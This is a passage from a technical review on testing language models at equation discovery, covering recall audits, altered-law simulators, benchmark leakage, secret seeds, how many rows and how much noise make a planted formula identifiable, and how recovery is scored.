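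Of the 118 tasks, there were 11 where all fourteen models recalled the formula, 61 where some but not all did, and 46 where none did. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44.1%), while GPT-6 recalled 33.9% and GPT-4o-mini 15.3%. To check that the audit could detect familiar formulas, Huang and colleagues applied it to the Feynman equations with ten OpenAI models. Those models recalled 58.8% of the Feynman equations, compared with 28.3% of the formulas in the new benchmark.

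A formula can be classified as "recalled by none" even if a model sometimes writes it correctly. A model that writes the correct formula 30% of the time has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, but only a 16% chance of reaching the three correct attempts the audit requires. The audit would therefore usually classify the formula as not recalled, even though a method that samples many candidates would soon find it.

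### How the simulators work

To build an altered law, several AI agents proposed changes to a published formula. Each changed formula had to run, fit the real data adequately and respect the problem's scientific constraints. A separate judge chose one of the formulas that met these requirements, based on its plausibility, simplicity and consistency with the source problem.

The developers then fitted the constants of the altered law to the real data and used what was left over as noise:

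1. They subtracted the law's predictions from the real measurements, using logarithms for some quantities that span several orders of magnitude.
2. They removed any local trend from these differences. Otherwise the simulator would have followed the altered law plus a second, unintended pattern.
3. For each query, the simulator draws one of the remaining differences at random from measurements with similar inputs and adds it to the law's prediction.

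The output is therefore

y = F(x) + α · (a difference drawn from nearby measurements)

where F is the altered law. The factor α shrinks the noise where necessary, so that the law accounts for at least about 90% of the variation. If the law's predictions have a variance of 4 and the differences a variance of 1, α is 0.67. The noise variance drops to 0.44, and 4 / 4.44 is 90%. The developers never increase the noise above its original level.

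A model starts with no observations and can run up to ten batches of queries. The number of input points per batch depends on the size of the original dataset, and the model can measure each point up to three times. These measurements are more realistic than the noiseless readings in NewtonBench because their errors have the size and shape of real measurement errors, or a reduced version of them.

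### Recall helped with the published part

The models recovered the published part of the altered law 92% of the time on the 11 tasks that every model could recall, but only 61% of the time on the 46 that none could. They recovered the complete law 12 to 13% of the time on both sets. GPT-6 recovered the complete law 42% of the time, and 39% of the time on the tasks that no model could recall. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law.

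The Beer–Lambert task is one of the 11. No model got beyond the published form on this task, but it would have looked solved if the benchmark had scored only the published part.

Although the rates for the complete law are equal, runs that got the published part right found the alteration less often when the original was familiar. About 13 to 14% of these runs found it when every model knew the original, compared with 20 to 21% when none did. Perhaps models are more likely to stop searching once they recognise a famous law. But with only 11 tasks in the familiar group, a few difficult alterations could produce the same gap.

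The audit and the simulators also do not always use the same published formula. The audit used the one with the best predictions, while the developers altered the one whose errors showed the least systematic pattern. A task can therefore count as unrecalled even if every model can recall the law that the developers altered, which could explain part of the 61%.

A more serious gap is that the audit never tested the altered laws themselves. Language models proposed them, and the judge favoured simple and plausible ones, so some may be easy to guess or already in use. One simulator gives the refractive index n of a crystal at wavelength λ:

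n² = A + B / (λ² − C) + D · λ²

GPT-5.5 recovered this law completely, but physicists have long used equations of this form for optical crystals such as beta barium borate, so the model may well have known it. Another alteration adds a term for how rock absorbs earthquake waves to a published ground-motion formula, but many other published formulas already have such a term. The 42% for GPT-6 may therefore include some altered laws that it could have written down without data. Running the same audit on the altered laws would show how many.

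### Fitting real data and recovering the altered law

Models that fit the real data well also tended to recover more of the altered laws, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two average scores across the fourteen models. But across individual tasks for GPT-6, the correlation was only 0.06, so the model's success on one version of a problem barely predicted its success on the other.

For example, on the real Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with yearly cycles and beat the best published formula. In the simulator, where the planted law was exponential growth above a constant level, it tried an exponential but submitted a quadratic, which fit the data well but had the wrong structure. With the crystals, GPT-5.5 identified the correct kind of equation in the simulator, but it used a different kind on the real data and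 did worse than the published formula.

The near-zero correlation means that success at fitting a real dataset is poor evidence that a model could recover a planted law in the same subject. The real data and the simulator follow different laws, so a formula's fit may still be related to its correctness on the same data. The recovery score also has only five levels, which makes a weak relationship harder to detect.

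### How a benchmark decays

After a benchmark paper publishes its formulas, later projects copy them. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts 664 symbolic regression tasks into a common format, each with its correct formula as executable code. Such collections make methods easier to compare, but if they are online they also give the formulas another way into training data, often in a new notation that exact-match filters would miss. Developers may not filter for these benchmarks at all. *K2-Horizon*, for example, removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results.

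Leaked problems can also raise scores on problems that have not leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each. When reworded problems made up only four in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark did not improve, but it was a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. If the same happens with equations, replacing the leaked formulas with new ones from the same generator would not fully restore a benchmark.

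Developers also train models on synthetic formulas deliberately. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 160,000 equations, with 1.8 billion tokens of data and descriptions. A program generated random expressions and assigned physical quantities to the variables, rejecting combinations with inconsistent units. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write each formula from its numerical data. They tested it on other equations from the same collection, counting a formula as accurate if all its predictions fell within a set tolerance.

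| Model or method | Accurate on the new collection |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.6% |
| PySR, a search program without a language model | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on formulas | 43.8% |
| The same with reinforcement learning and refinement | 55.1% |

This training is a legitimate way to improve a method, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with the generator. Removing the physical descriptions barely changed the accuracy (43.0% instead of 43.8%), so the gain can't have come mainly from variable names. The full method also beat PySR on the rearranged Feynman equations in LSR-Transform, by 41.4% to 34.2%, which suggests some of what it learned is useful beyond its own generator. A data-blind run on the test equations would have helped show how much the method could predict without the numbers.

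### Fresh formulas and private seeds

Drawing new formulas for every test is the most direct remedy for leaks. The 1/M guarantee then holds for each new draw, whatever formulas were published before. It holds even for a model trained on the generator, provided all M formulas are equally likely. However, many grammars favour short formulas, and a trained model can learn to guess those first. The limit is then the probability of the most likely formula rather than 1/M.

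Training on the generator gives a model a second advantage, which remains even when the test formulas are new. A model that has learned the 193,536 possible forms in the example needs fewer rows to find the right one than a model that has to consider every formula. It still infers the answer from the data, but it starts with better prior knowledge than it would have on a real scientific problem. A tester can look for this advantage by also changing the generator, for instance by adding functions that the old version never used. If a model then does much worse while a conventional search program does about as well as before, the model was probably relying on patterns specific to the old generator.

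New draws also differ in difficulty, so scores from March and September are not directly comparable. Running the old and new models on the same fresh set avoids this problem, if the old model is still available.

A tester can publish the code of a formula generator and still keep the test formulas secret by withholding the seed, the number from which the program computes all its random choices. The same seed always produces the same formulas, so the tester can release it after the test to let others reproduce the set. Once the seed is public, the set should be retired.

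The seed has to be hard to guess. If it is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the generator can produce at most 1,000 different test sets, however large its grammar is, and anyone can generate them all. Familiar choices like 0 and 42 are even easier to guess. A random 128-bit seed removes this problem.

When the seed is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tester tried several and kept the one that gave the most convenient result. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed and the program. The hash doesn't reveal a long random seed, but it lets anyone check later that the tester didn't change the seed or the program. The tester could still do trial runs before publishing the hash. For stronger protection, the tester can combine the secret seed with a public random number announced after the hash, such as the result of a lottery draw named in advance.

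Keeping the seed private also doesn't hide the data from a company that runs the model on its own servers, because the company receives the description, the rows, and often the correct formula in the model's answer. If it keeps these records for training, the set has leaked even though the tester published nothing. Testers can reduce the effect of a leak by using each set only once, or avoid the leak by running an open model locally.

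Formulas written by people are harder to replace, but a random draw can still help. SciLaws-Bench had a judge select the best of several acceptable alterations for each law. It could instead draw one at random and keep the choice secret. With eight acceptable alterations, a model that knew all of them would guess the right one only one time in eight. That is poor protection for a single problem, but over 20 such problems the model would average only 2.5 correct guesses.

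## Choosing sample size, noise and number of variables

Even if no model can guess the planted formula, the test is informative only when the data make the formula identifiable but not easy to find. When a table has too few rows or too much noise, many formulas fit it about equally well, and no method can tell from the data which one the tester planted. A success then points to recall, a domain prior or luck. When a table has thousands of clean rows and only a few variables, a semantics-free search finds the formula too, so a success doesn't show what the language model contributed.

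### When no method can find the formula

A formula is identifiable if the data are enough to distinguish it from other formulas. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied how noise prevents this. They generated tables of 25 to 400 rows from planted formulas with two variables, then ran a program that rates formulas on both fit and simplicity. In tests of one planted formula with 100 rows, it always got the best rating at low noise. Other formulas began to rate better on some tables when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.6, and did so on nearly all tables when it was above 2.

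They also derived an upper limit on the noise by comparing the planted formula with the simplest possible rival, a constant:

s_max = σ / √( R^(2/n) · n^((k−1)/n) − 1 )

σ is the standard deviation of the formula's noise-free output, n is the number of rows, k is the number of constants in the formula, and R is the prior probability of the constant divided by that of the planted formula. Suppose the formula has three constants and R is 193,536, the number of forms in the random grammar described earlier.

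| Rows | Highest tolerable noise, relative to σ |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 3.2 |

Above these noise levels, "y is constant plus noise" explains a typical table better than the planted formula does. The true limit may be lower, because some other formula may explain the data better than the planted one with less noise, but in the experiments the planted formula stopped being the best explanation close to these levels.

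Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that when the true formula can't be recovered from the data, the chosen formula still predicts about as well as the noise allows. Good predictions on noisy data are therefore weak evidence that a method found the true formula. A tester can deliberately include a few tables from which the planted formula can't be recovered. If a method returns that formula anyway, it almost certainly didn't infer it from the data.

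### When blind search finds it

LSR-Synth is close to the opposite extreme. In *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) ran the search program PySR on LSR-Synth's 129 problems. They counted a problem as solved if PySR's formula explained at least 99% of the variation in the test data.

| PySR's time per problem | Solved within the training range | Solved outside it |
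| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 65% | 26% |
| 1 minute | 92% | 49% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 70% |

Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, gave the biology problems from the same set to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Depending on how they organised the search, the model's programs predicted every training value to within 10% on 96.5% or 98.4% of the problems. This criterion differs from the one used for PySR, but both methods score so close to the maximum that these results can't show what the language model added. Scores outside the training range still leave some room to detect a difference.

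Simple formulas make a problem easy, as abundant data does. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) calls many of the Feynman problems trivial for this reason.

### A guide to the number of rows

A short calculation gives a rough idea of where the useful range begins. Suppose the planted formula is f, and each row contains

y = f(x) + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance s². A rival formula g differs from f by Δ = f(x) − g(x) on each row, and the average of Δ² over the rows is D². The calculation finds how many rows make it unlikely that any rival fits better than f.

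1. The squared errors of f add up to Σε², and those of g to Σ(ε + Δ)². Expanding the second sum shows that g fits better only if ΣεΔ is below −nD²/2. The noise has to line up with the gap between the formulas and cancel it.
2. ΣεΔ is a weighted sum of Gaussian errors, so it is Gaussian itself, with mean zero and variance n·s²·D². The threshold −nD²/2 lies √n·D/(2s) standard deviations below the mean.
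3. A Gaussian variable falls more than t standard deviations below its mean with probability at most ½·exp(−t²/2). The chance that this one rival fits better is therefore at most ½·exp(−nD²/(8s²)).
4. With M rivals, the chance that at least one of them fits better is no more than the sum of their separate chances, (M/2)·exp(−nD²/(8s²)).
5. Requiring this to be at most d and solving for n gives

n ≥ (8s²/D²) · ln( M/(2d) )

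For the grammar with 193,536 forms, a D²/s² of 0.05 and a 5% risk of error, the guide gives (8/0.05) × ln(1,935,360), or about 160 × 14.48, which is about 2,320 rows. A D²/s² of 0.05 means that the closest rival typically differs from the planted formula by 0.22 noise standard deviations. If the noise is a tenth of the target's own spread, the rival's predictions differ from the planted formula's by about 2% of that spread, which is why it takes so many rows to reject the rival. Halving the noise cuts the number of rows needed to a quarter.

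If a language model's prior knowledge of the field correctly narrows the 193,536 forms to 50, the guide's requirement falls from 2,320 rows to about 1,000. Tests between those two sizes have the best chance of showing how much domain knowledge helps, because a method with that knowledge may have enough data while one without it does not.

The calculation is only a guide because it assumes that all constants are known, whereas in practice an optimiser fits them. Fitting a rival formula's constants can bring it closer to the planted formula, which makes D² smaller. The tester can allow for this by fitting each rival to noise-free data and measuring the remaining gap. Each fitted constant also absorbs some noise, lowering the sum of squared errors by about s² on average, which favours formulas with more constants.

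Some rival formulas can match the planted one arbitrarily closely. If the planted formula is k·x, for example, a·sin(b·x) is nearly identical when b is tiny and a = k/b. D² can then be practically zero, and no number of rows is enough to tell the two apart. A method has to reject such rivals for their added complexity, since they fit the data practically as well.

The guide is otherwise cautious. It adds up the chances of all rivals as if they never overlapped, and treats every rival as if it were as close as the closest one, so fewer rows may be enough in practice.

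### More variables

Increasing the number of variables from eight to 40 raises the number of ways the random grammar can choose three of them from 56 to 9,880. The number of rivals, M, therefore grows by a factor of 176, to about 34 million. The number of rows in the guide grows by a factor of only 1.36, to about 3,140, because it depends on the logarithm of M.

Search time grows far more. At a hundredth of a second per fit, trying every form would take almost four days instead of 32 minutes. Longer formulas widen this gap. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) counts about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the 40 nodes of the longest Feynman equation, even with the shape of its expression tree known. With M at that value and D²/s² still at 0.05, the guide gives about 12,200 rows, a modest table, but trying every candidate at the same speed would take about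 4 × 10²² years.

D²/s² may not stay at 0.05, though, since a larger set of formulas usually contains closer rivals. Even so, extra variables and longer formulas add more to the work of searching than to the amount of data needed. A language model should help with the search because it can dismiss most candidates without fitting them.

Adding irrelevant variables is an easy way to test whether a method can identify the relevant ones. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench's tasks supply only the relevant variables. If the columns in a table have realistic names, a model may discard the irrelevant ones by name alone, unless those names sound relevant.

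Irrelevant columns are most harmful in small tables. With 40 columns of pure noise, the strongest chance correlation with the target is typically about 0.43 in a table of 30 rows and about 0.08 in a table of 1,000 rows. A method that picks variables by correlation would therefore often pick a useless column from the small table.

### Input ranges that hide the formula

The gap D between two formulas depends on where the tester samples the inputs. The force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle, but for small angles a straight line is nearly as good. Suppose the planted formula is sin θ, the rival is k·θ with k fitted, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. With angles spread evenly from zero up to a maximum, the guide gives these figures for rejecting this one rival at a 5% risk:

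| Largest angle | Rows needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 radians (11°) | more than 45,000 |
| 0.5 radians (29°) | about 190 |
| 1.5 radians (86°) | a handful |

In the narrowest range, the two formulas cannot be told apart using any ordinary table, so a model that returned the sine from 200 such rows would be relying on what it already knew about pendulums.

Symbolic regression researchers have run into the same problem. Nguyen-12, a standard test formula, is x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y with both inputs between 0 and 1. In that range, x⁴ − x³ stays between −0.11 and 0, so many other expressions can approximate it. *DIGEST* (2026) uses a version with inputs between 0 and 10, where the fourth power dominates.

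Real data can have this weakness too. In galaxies, the observed acceleration is closely related to the acceleration expected from the visible matter alone. Some take this as evidence for Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), a proposal that the laws of motion or gravity differ at very low accelerations. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, searched exhaustively for simple formulas that fit the measurements, then repeated the search on artificial measurements generated from MOND. They concluded that symbolic regression would not be expected to recover the MOND formula even from the artificial data, because the accelerations span too narrow a range and the errors are too large. A later review, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), makes the same point about the Friedmann equation,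 which describes the expansion of the universe.

Before testing a language model, it is worth running their check, an exhaustive search over a limited set of formulas that includes the planted one. If other formulas often score better than the planted one, the table contains too little information to identify it.

Widening the range has drawbacks, however. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) counts a wide input range as making a problem more complex. If the distance in Newton's law runs from 0.1 to 100, the force varies by a factor of a million, and a squared-error score depends almost entirely on the shortest distances. Using the logarithm of the force reduces this problem.

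The scale of the inputs can also make a method fail for reasons unrelated to inference. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on inputs near zero to write formulas from numbers. On LSR-Synth, where temperatures run from 273 to 543, it solved 17% of the problems within the training range. Rescaling the inputs raised this to 57%.

Correlated inputs also shrink the gap. Suppose the planted formula is a constant times x₁ and the rival is a constant times x₂. Telling them apart takes about five times as many rows when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 as when they are uncorrelated, and about fifty times as many at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, no number of rows is enough. OpenHypBench can include correlated decoys partly because its tables have millions of rows.

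If several answers fit the data equally well, the tester can ask for all of them. *HypoSpace* (2025) does this with problems such as inferring causal graphs, where the full set of hypotheses consistent with the observations is known. It draws as many proposals from the model as there are valid hypotheses and checks whether the proposals are valid and distinct. This avoids penalising a method for naming a valid alternative to the planted answer.

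### Noise in the outputs and in the inputs

Published noise levels are hard to compare because papers define them differently. For Wang and colleagues, a level of 0.1 means that the standard deviation of the noise is 10% of the target's root mean square. In *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026), 0.1 means that noise makes up a tenth of the total variance, so its standard deviation is a third of the target's. For a target centred on zero, the second definition gives about 11 times the noise variance and, by the guide, requires about 11 times as many rows. Reporting noise as a fraction of the target's standard deviation would avoid the confusion.

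Noise in the training data can produce formulas that fit well within the training range but fail far outside it. Wang and colleagues ran several methods on 99 Feynman equations, then moved the test inputs by up to 128 times the width of the training range. At a noise level of 0.1, LLM-SR with Llama-3.1-8B solved 84% of the problems within the training range but fewer than 5% at the greatest distance. PySR, with 30 minutes per problem, solved 51% at that distance, compared with 78% when the data were clean. Some of these failures may come from formulas with the correct structure but slightly wrong constants, since a small error in an exponent causes a large error that far from the training range.

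Test data should normally be noise-free. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* adds noise only to the data used for fitting and tuning, so the planted formula can still have zero error on the test data. But noise-free values must not help a method choose its answer. In *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025), the program searches with noisy data but refits its best candidates to the clean data to decide when to stop. Success then shows that the right formula was among the candidates, but not that the program would have chosen it from noisy data alone.

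Errors in the inputs do more lasting damage than errors in the output. Imagine estimating the exponent in Newton's law from the slope of a straight line through log F plotted against log r. Errors in the force scatter the points up and down and average out as rows accumulate. Errors in the distance scatter them sideways, which flattens the line:

fitted exponent = true exponent × V / (V + E)

If the variance of the errors in log r is a third of the variance of the true log r, an exponent of 2 will be estimated as 1.5. Adding rows will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. For distances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 2 metres, errors of about 12% in r are enough to cause this.

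Such a table would seem to support the altered law with r^1.5, although the tester planted Newton's. A model could then get the right answer by reciting Newton's law without reading the rows, and the wrong one by fitting them carefully. It is safer to add noise only to the output, as SciLaws-Bench does with its realistic measurement errors. A tester who wants to study input errors should tell every method how large those errors are.

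### Language models reading nameless tables

Most methods for equation discovery leave the arithmetic to a program. If the language model reads the rows itself, too many columns can cause problems even when there is plenty of data.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, studied this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first checked whether the models had memorised well-known datasets, using four tests:

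- continuing the file from its first rows
- writing the next row after a few rows from a random place in the file
- filling in one highly distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals
- giving the first token of the next row

Nobody can work out such values from general knowledge, so a model that consistently gets them right must have seen them. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular datasets. There was also evidence that both had memorised rows from elsewhere in the file for four of these datasets, including the Titanic passenger list and the Iris flower measurements. The tests found no memorisation of five less accessible or newer datasets, although a prompt can fail to bring out what a model has memorised.

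The models then predicted an outcome from 20 solved examples, with the table in four formats. These are GPT-4's accuracies on a memorised dataset and on a newer one about incomes:

| Format | Titanic | ACS Income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96% | 78% |
| Some digits changed, identifiers disguised | 82% | 78% |
| Columns renamed with the same meaning, values rounded | 80% | 77% |
| Neutral names, rescaled values | 65% | 57% |

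Changing a few digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy only on the memorised data. Removing the data's meaning lowered it on the new data too, which suggests that much of GPT-4's accuracy on the new table came from knowledge about income rather than from the 20 examples.

To test the models on data whose meaning could not help them, Bordt and colleagues planted a random linear rule. Each row contained random numbers, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of them was positive. With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the label of the most similar example. As the number of columns grew, the models' accuracy fell faster than that of the standard programs. With eight columns, GPT-3.5 hardly improved as it received more examples. GPT-4 kept improving, and with 200 examples it matched the nearest-neighbour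 program but not logistic regression.

Those models are old, but a newer one has the same weakness. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put whole tables into the prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it no tools. They also tested for memorisation by removing every row of one class from the examples. A program that learns only from the prompt cannot predict the missing class, yet Claude named it almost perfectly for the Iris and breast cancer datasets. They excluded such datasets from the main analysis.

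One study varied the number of columns without changing the underlying problem by replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. The same thing happened on artificial problems with only two underlying dimensions, where the extra columns were redundant. Claude could find and copy an answer hidden in one of 60 columns, so its difficulty was in combining columns, not in reading wide tables. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a model that can write and run code.

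Other recent comparisons also find that language models benefit less from extra rows than conventional methods do. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of examples from 8 to 16 raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 57.8% to 60.0% and a random forest's from 59.1% to 63.5%.

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many labelled rows prior knowledge can replace. On real tables with meaningful names, the larger models tested predicted about as well without any labelled examples as a specialised program did when given 16 of them. A realistic table with only a dozen or so rows therefore mostly tests prior knowledge.

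They also report that predictions without examples get worse as artificial tables become more complex, with GPT-4o-mini's score falling from 0.608 to 0.526 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This drop is less informative than it looks because their scoring replaces any score below 0.5 with one minus that score. A model that guesses the direction of an effect wrongly therefore gets the same credit as one that guesses it correctly, and in simple tables even an arbitrary guess can score well above 0.5.

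### Varying rows and noise together

A single combination of sample size and noise level can miss the informative range, so it is better to try several. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) tested one cubic formula at 16 such combinations, with 100 runs of each. Its method recovered the formula more often than a conventional program in every combination.

In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) ran a similar experiment with logical rules. One dataset describes shoes and labels them as suitable for business or not, while another describes arrangements of coloured pieces. The datasets had 50, 100 or 200 examples, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels flipped. In their method, a language model defines the vocabulary and a solver searches for the rules. With 50 examples, their method did about as well as two methods that rely more on the language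 model did with 100.

The calculation is slightly different when labels are flipped. Only rows on which two rules disagree help choose between them, and the wrong rule can fit as well as the right one only if at least half of those rows have flipped labels. With m such rows and a flip rate p, the probability of this is at most (2√(p(1−p)))^m. This bound falls below 5% with about 6 rows at a flip rate of 10% and 14 rows at 20%. If the rules disagree on one row in ten, that means 60 or 140 training rows. A dataset of 100 examples had 80 for training, so it was probably large enough to reject the wrong rule at the lower flip rate but not at the higher one.

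As noise increased, accuracy fell for the solver-based method and for one of its competitors, but hardly changed for the other, HypoGeniC. This stability could mean that HypoGeniC copes well with errors or that it makes little use of the labels. One of the planted rules says that expensive black leather formal shoes are suitable for business, which a model could guess. Yang and colleagues attribute the stability to HypoGeniC's reliance on what the language model can already do. The differences are also uncertain because each setting with 100 examples had only 60 test items across three datasets, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

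Recent tests of formula recovery often use small tables. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* uses 100 and 200 rows and counts a formula as recovered if it explains more than 99% of the noise-free variation. At its higher noise level, ruling out a hypothetical 193,536 rival formulas that each differ from the planted one by 1% of the variation would take nearly 1,300 rows. A method could therefore pass with a formula that the data can't distinguish from the planted one.

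*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses as few as 34 observations. With 34 rows and 193,536 rival formulas, the guide requires the closest rival to differ from the planted formula by almost twice the noise. However, the methods in this paper choose their own measurements and can take them where the rivals' predictions differ most, which increases the gap without adding rows. In the paper's chemistry tasks, the measured rate is the product of a reaction law and a factor for temperature and acidity. According to the paper, a method can predict this product well and still get the reaction law wrong, because errors in the two parts can cancel.

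For the grammar with eight variables, a tester might use the guide's figure of 2,320 rows, a quarter as many (580) and four times as many (9,280). Each smaller table should be part of the next larger one, so that only the number of rows changes. If a method's score rises with the number of rows, the method is using the extra data. If the score stays low at all three sizes, the search is probably what limits it. If the score is already high at 580 rows, the tester should try smaller tables and a data-blind run.

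## Scoring whether the formula was recovered

Whether a method's score rises with the number of rows also depends on what counts as success. Suppose the planted formula is

y = x² / (1 + x⁴)

and the method returns y = x². Its relative error is

( x² − x²/(1 + x⁴) ) ÷ ( x²/(1 + x⁴) ) = (1 + x⁴) − 1 = x⁴

The error of the method's formula, x², never exceeds 6.25% on inputs from 0 to 0.5, so it passes a test that tolerates 10%. At x = 2, the planted formula gives 0.24 and the method's formula gives 4, an error of 1,600%. The structure is also wrong, because the planted curve peaks at x = 1 and then falls, while x² keeps rising.

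The table shows how this answer does on seven scores, roughly from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Score | What it measures | Result for x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NMSE | squared error on inputs from 0 to 0.5 | 0.0034 |
| Accuracy within a tolerance | whether errors on those inputs stay within 10% | pass |
| Out-of-distribution error | NMSE on inputs from 0.5 to 2 | over 400 |
| Share of true variables found | planted variables that appear in the answer | 100% |
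| Share of true terms found | planted terms that appear in the answer | 0% |
| Symbolic accuracy | right structure, whatever the constants | fail |
| Exact recovery with constants | right structure and right constants | fail |

### Scores based on predictions

With ŷ for the prediction, y for the true value and ȳ for the mean of the true values,

NMSE = Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A formula's R², the share of the variation it explains, equals 1 − NMSE, as *EGG-SR* (2025) notes. In the example, x² explains 99.7% of the variation on the narrow range, so it would count as a solution under the 99% criterion in the PySR experiment on LSR-Synth.

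NMSE sums the errors over all points, so it can hide a large relative error where the true values are small. When NMSE is averaged over many problems, one very bad failure can also outweigh a hundred good fits. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports medians. In its method, IGSR, a language model proposes terms and a program keeps the ones that reduce the error most.

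Accuracy within a tolerance τ limits the influence of bad failures by giving each problem a pass or a fail:

Acc(τ) = 1 if |ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ τ at every test point, and 0 otherwise

The overall score is the share of problems that pass. This is the definition in *LLM-SRBench*. *SR-Scientist* prints the same formula but discards the worst 5% of predictions first, so only the remaining 95% have to pass. Xie and colleagues use the same name for the fraction of points within the tolerance. If the inputs run evenly from 0 to 0.58, x² gets a different result under each definition:

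| Definition | Result for x² at a 10% tolerance |
| --- | --- |
| Every point must pass (*LLM-SRBench*) | fail, because the largest error is 11.3% |
| The best 95% of points must pass (*SR-Scientist*) | pass, because the largest remaining error is 9.2% |
| Fraction of points that pass (Xie and colleagues) | 97% |

Papers sometimes compare scores computed under these different definitions, although such scores are not comparable. *From Score to Diagnosis* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PostDiag, which finds where a candidate formula fails and has a language model revise it. The paper reports that LLM-SR with PostDiag passed 31.0% of LSR-Synth problems at a 1% tolerance, and compares this with the 30.5% that SR-Scientist's developers had reported for LLM-SR alone with ten times as many model calls. Li and colleagues print the every-point formula. If they applied it as printed, the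 comparison understates their improvement, because SR-Scientist's figure leaves out the worst 5% of points. If they also left out those points, the comparison is fair in this respect but the printed formula is incomplete.

Saveliev and colleagues describe the score in yet another way, as the share of runs with an NMSE below 0.1. Their results contradict this description. LaSR, one of the methods they tested, had a median NMSE of about 0.009, so at least half of its results should have passed, but they report a score of 7.8%. They probably calculated something stricter than they described.

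Relative error also exaggerates small misses when the true value is near zero. If the true value is 0.001 and the prediction is 0.002, the error is 100%, even if the target ranges from −5 to 5. An oscillator's acceleration crosses zero repeatedly, so a very good formula can fail the every-point test because of a few points where the absolute error is tiny. One remedy is to discard the worst 5% of points. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses a better remedy, dividing the error by the target's standard deviation, which is the same at every point.

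### Testing outside the training range

An out-of-distribution test applies the same formulas to inputs the method has not seen. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its value with a cooling object. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes is accurate for those minutes but later predicts temperatures below room temperature. A formula from PySR extrapolated much better.

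The test works only if the new range extends far enough beyond the old one. LSR-Synth holds out the last tenth of the time range, or the highest temperatures for materials, which extends the training range by about a ninth. Extending the example's range by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.556, would raise the largest error of x² to only 9.5%, so x² would still pass at the 10% threshold.

Conditions later in a run aren't always new. In a reaction that only uses up a chemical, the last tenth of the run has the lowest concentrations. At those concentrations, the invented saturating term in LSR-Synth is especially hard to tell from the textbook term.

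Testing further out can also hide a mistake in the recovered formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which slight noise makes indistinguishable at large x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds only 0.05%. The best test range is one where the planted formula differs clearly from the most likely alternatives, including the original law if the tester made the formula by altering one.

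### Scores based on the formula

The share of true variables found is the number of planted variables in the answer divided by the number of planted variables. It does not measure how the variables enter the formula, so if x is the only planted variable, an answer of x² scores 100% whatever the true formula is. A formula that uses every column in the table also scores 100%, which is why Zhang and colleagues use an F1 score that penalises irrelevant variables.

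For terms, Saveliev and colleagues split both formulas into the parts that are added together. They remove the coefficient in front of each part and set decimal constants inside it to 1, so that 0.42·sin(1.01·t) becomes sin(t). Then

share of true terms found = planted terms that appear in the answer / planted terms

The planted formula in the example is a single term, so x² scores zero. For the LSR-Synth reaction with the rate −k·A² + k_z·A² / (1 + β·A⁴), a method that returns only the textbook term −k·A² scores 50%. A tester interested in recall should therefore report the score on the invented terms separately.

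Extra terms don't lower this score, so IGSR, which keeps up to six terms, has several chances to include a planted one. The tester should also report how many of the returned terms are correct. Before counting, the tester should expand both the planted and returned formulas, because x·(x + 1) is one term as written but two after multiplying out.

Symbolic accuracy covers the whole structure but ignores constants, so 3x² / (1 + 5x⁴) would count as correct in the example. Exact recovery also requires every constant to be close to its planted value, for instance

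|fitted constant − planted constant| ≤ 0.01 · |planted constant|

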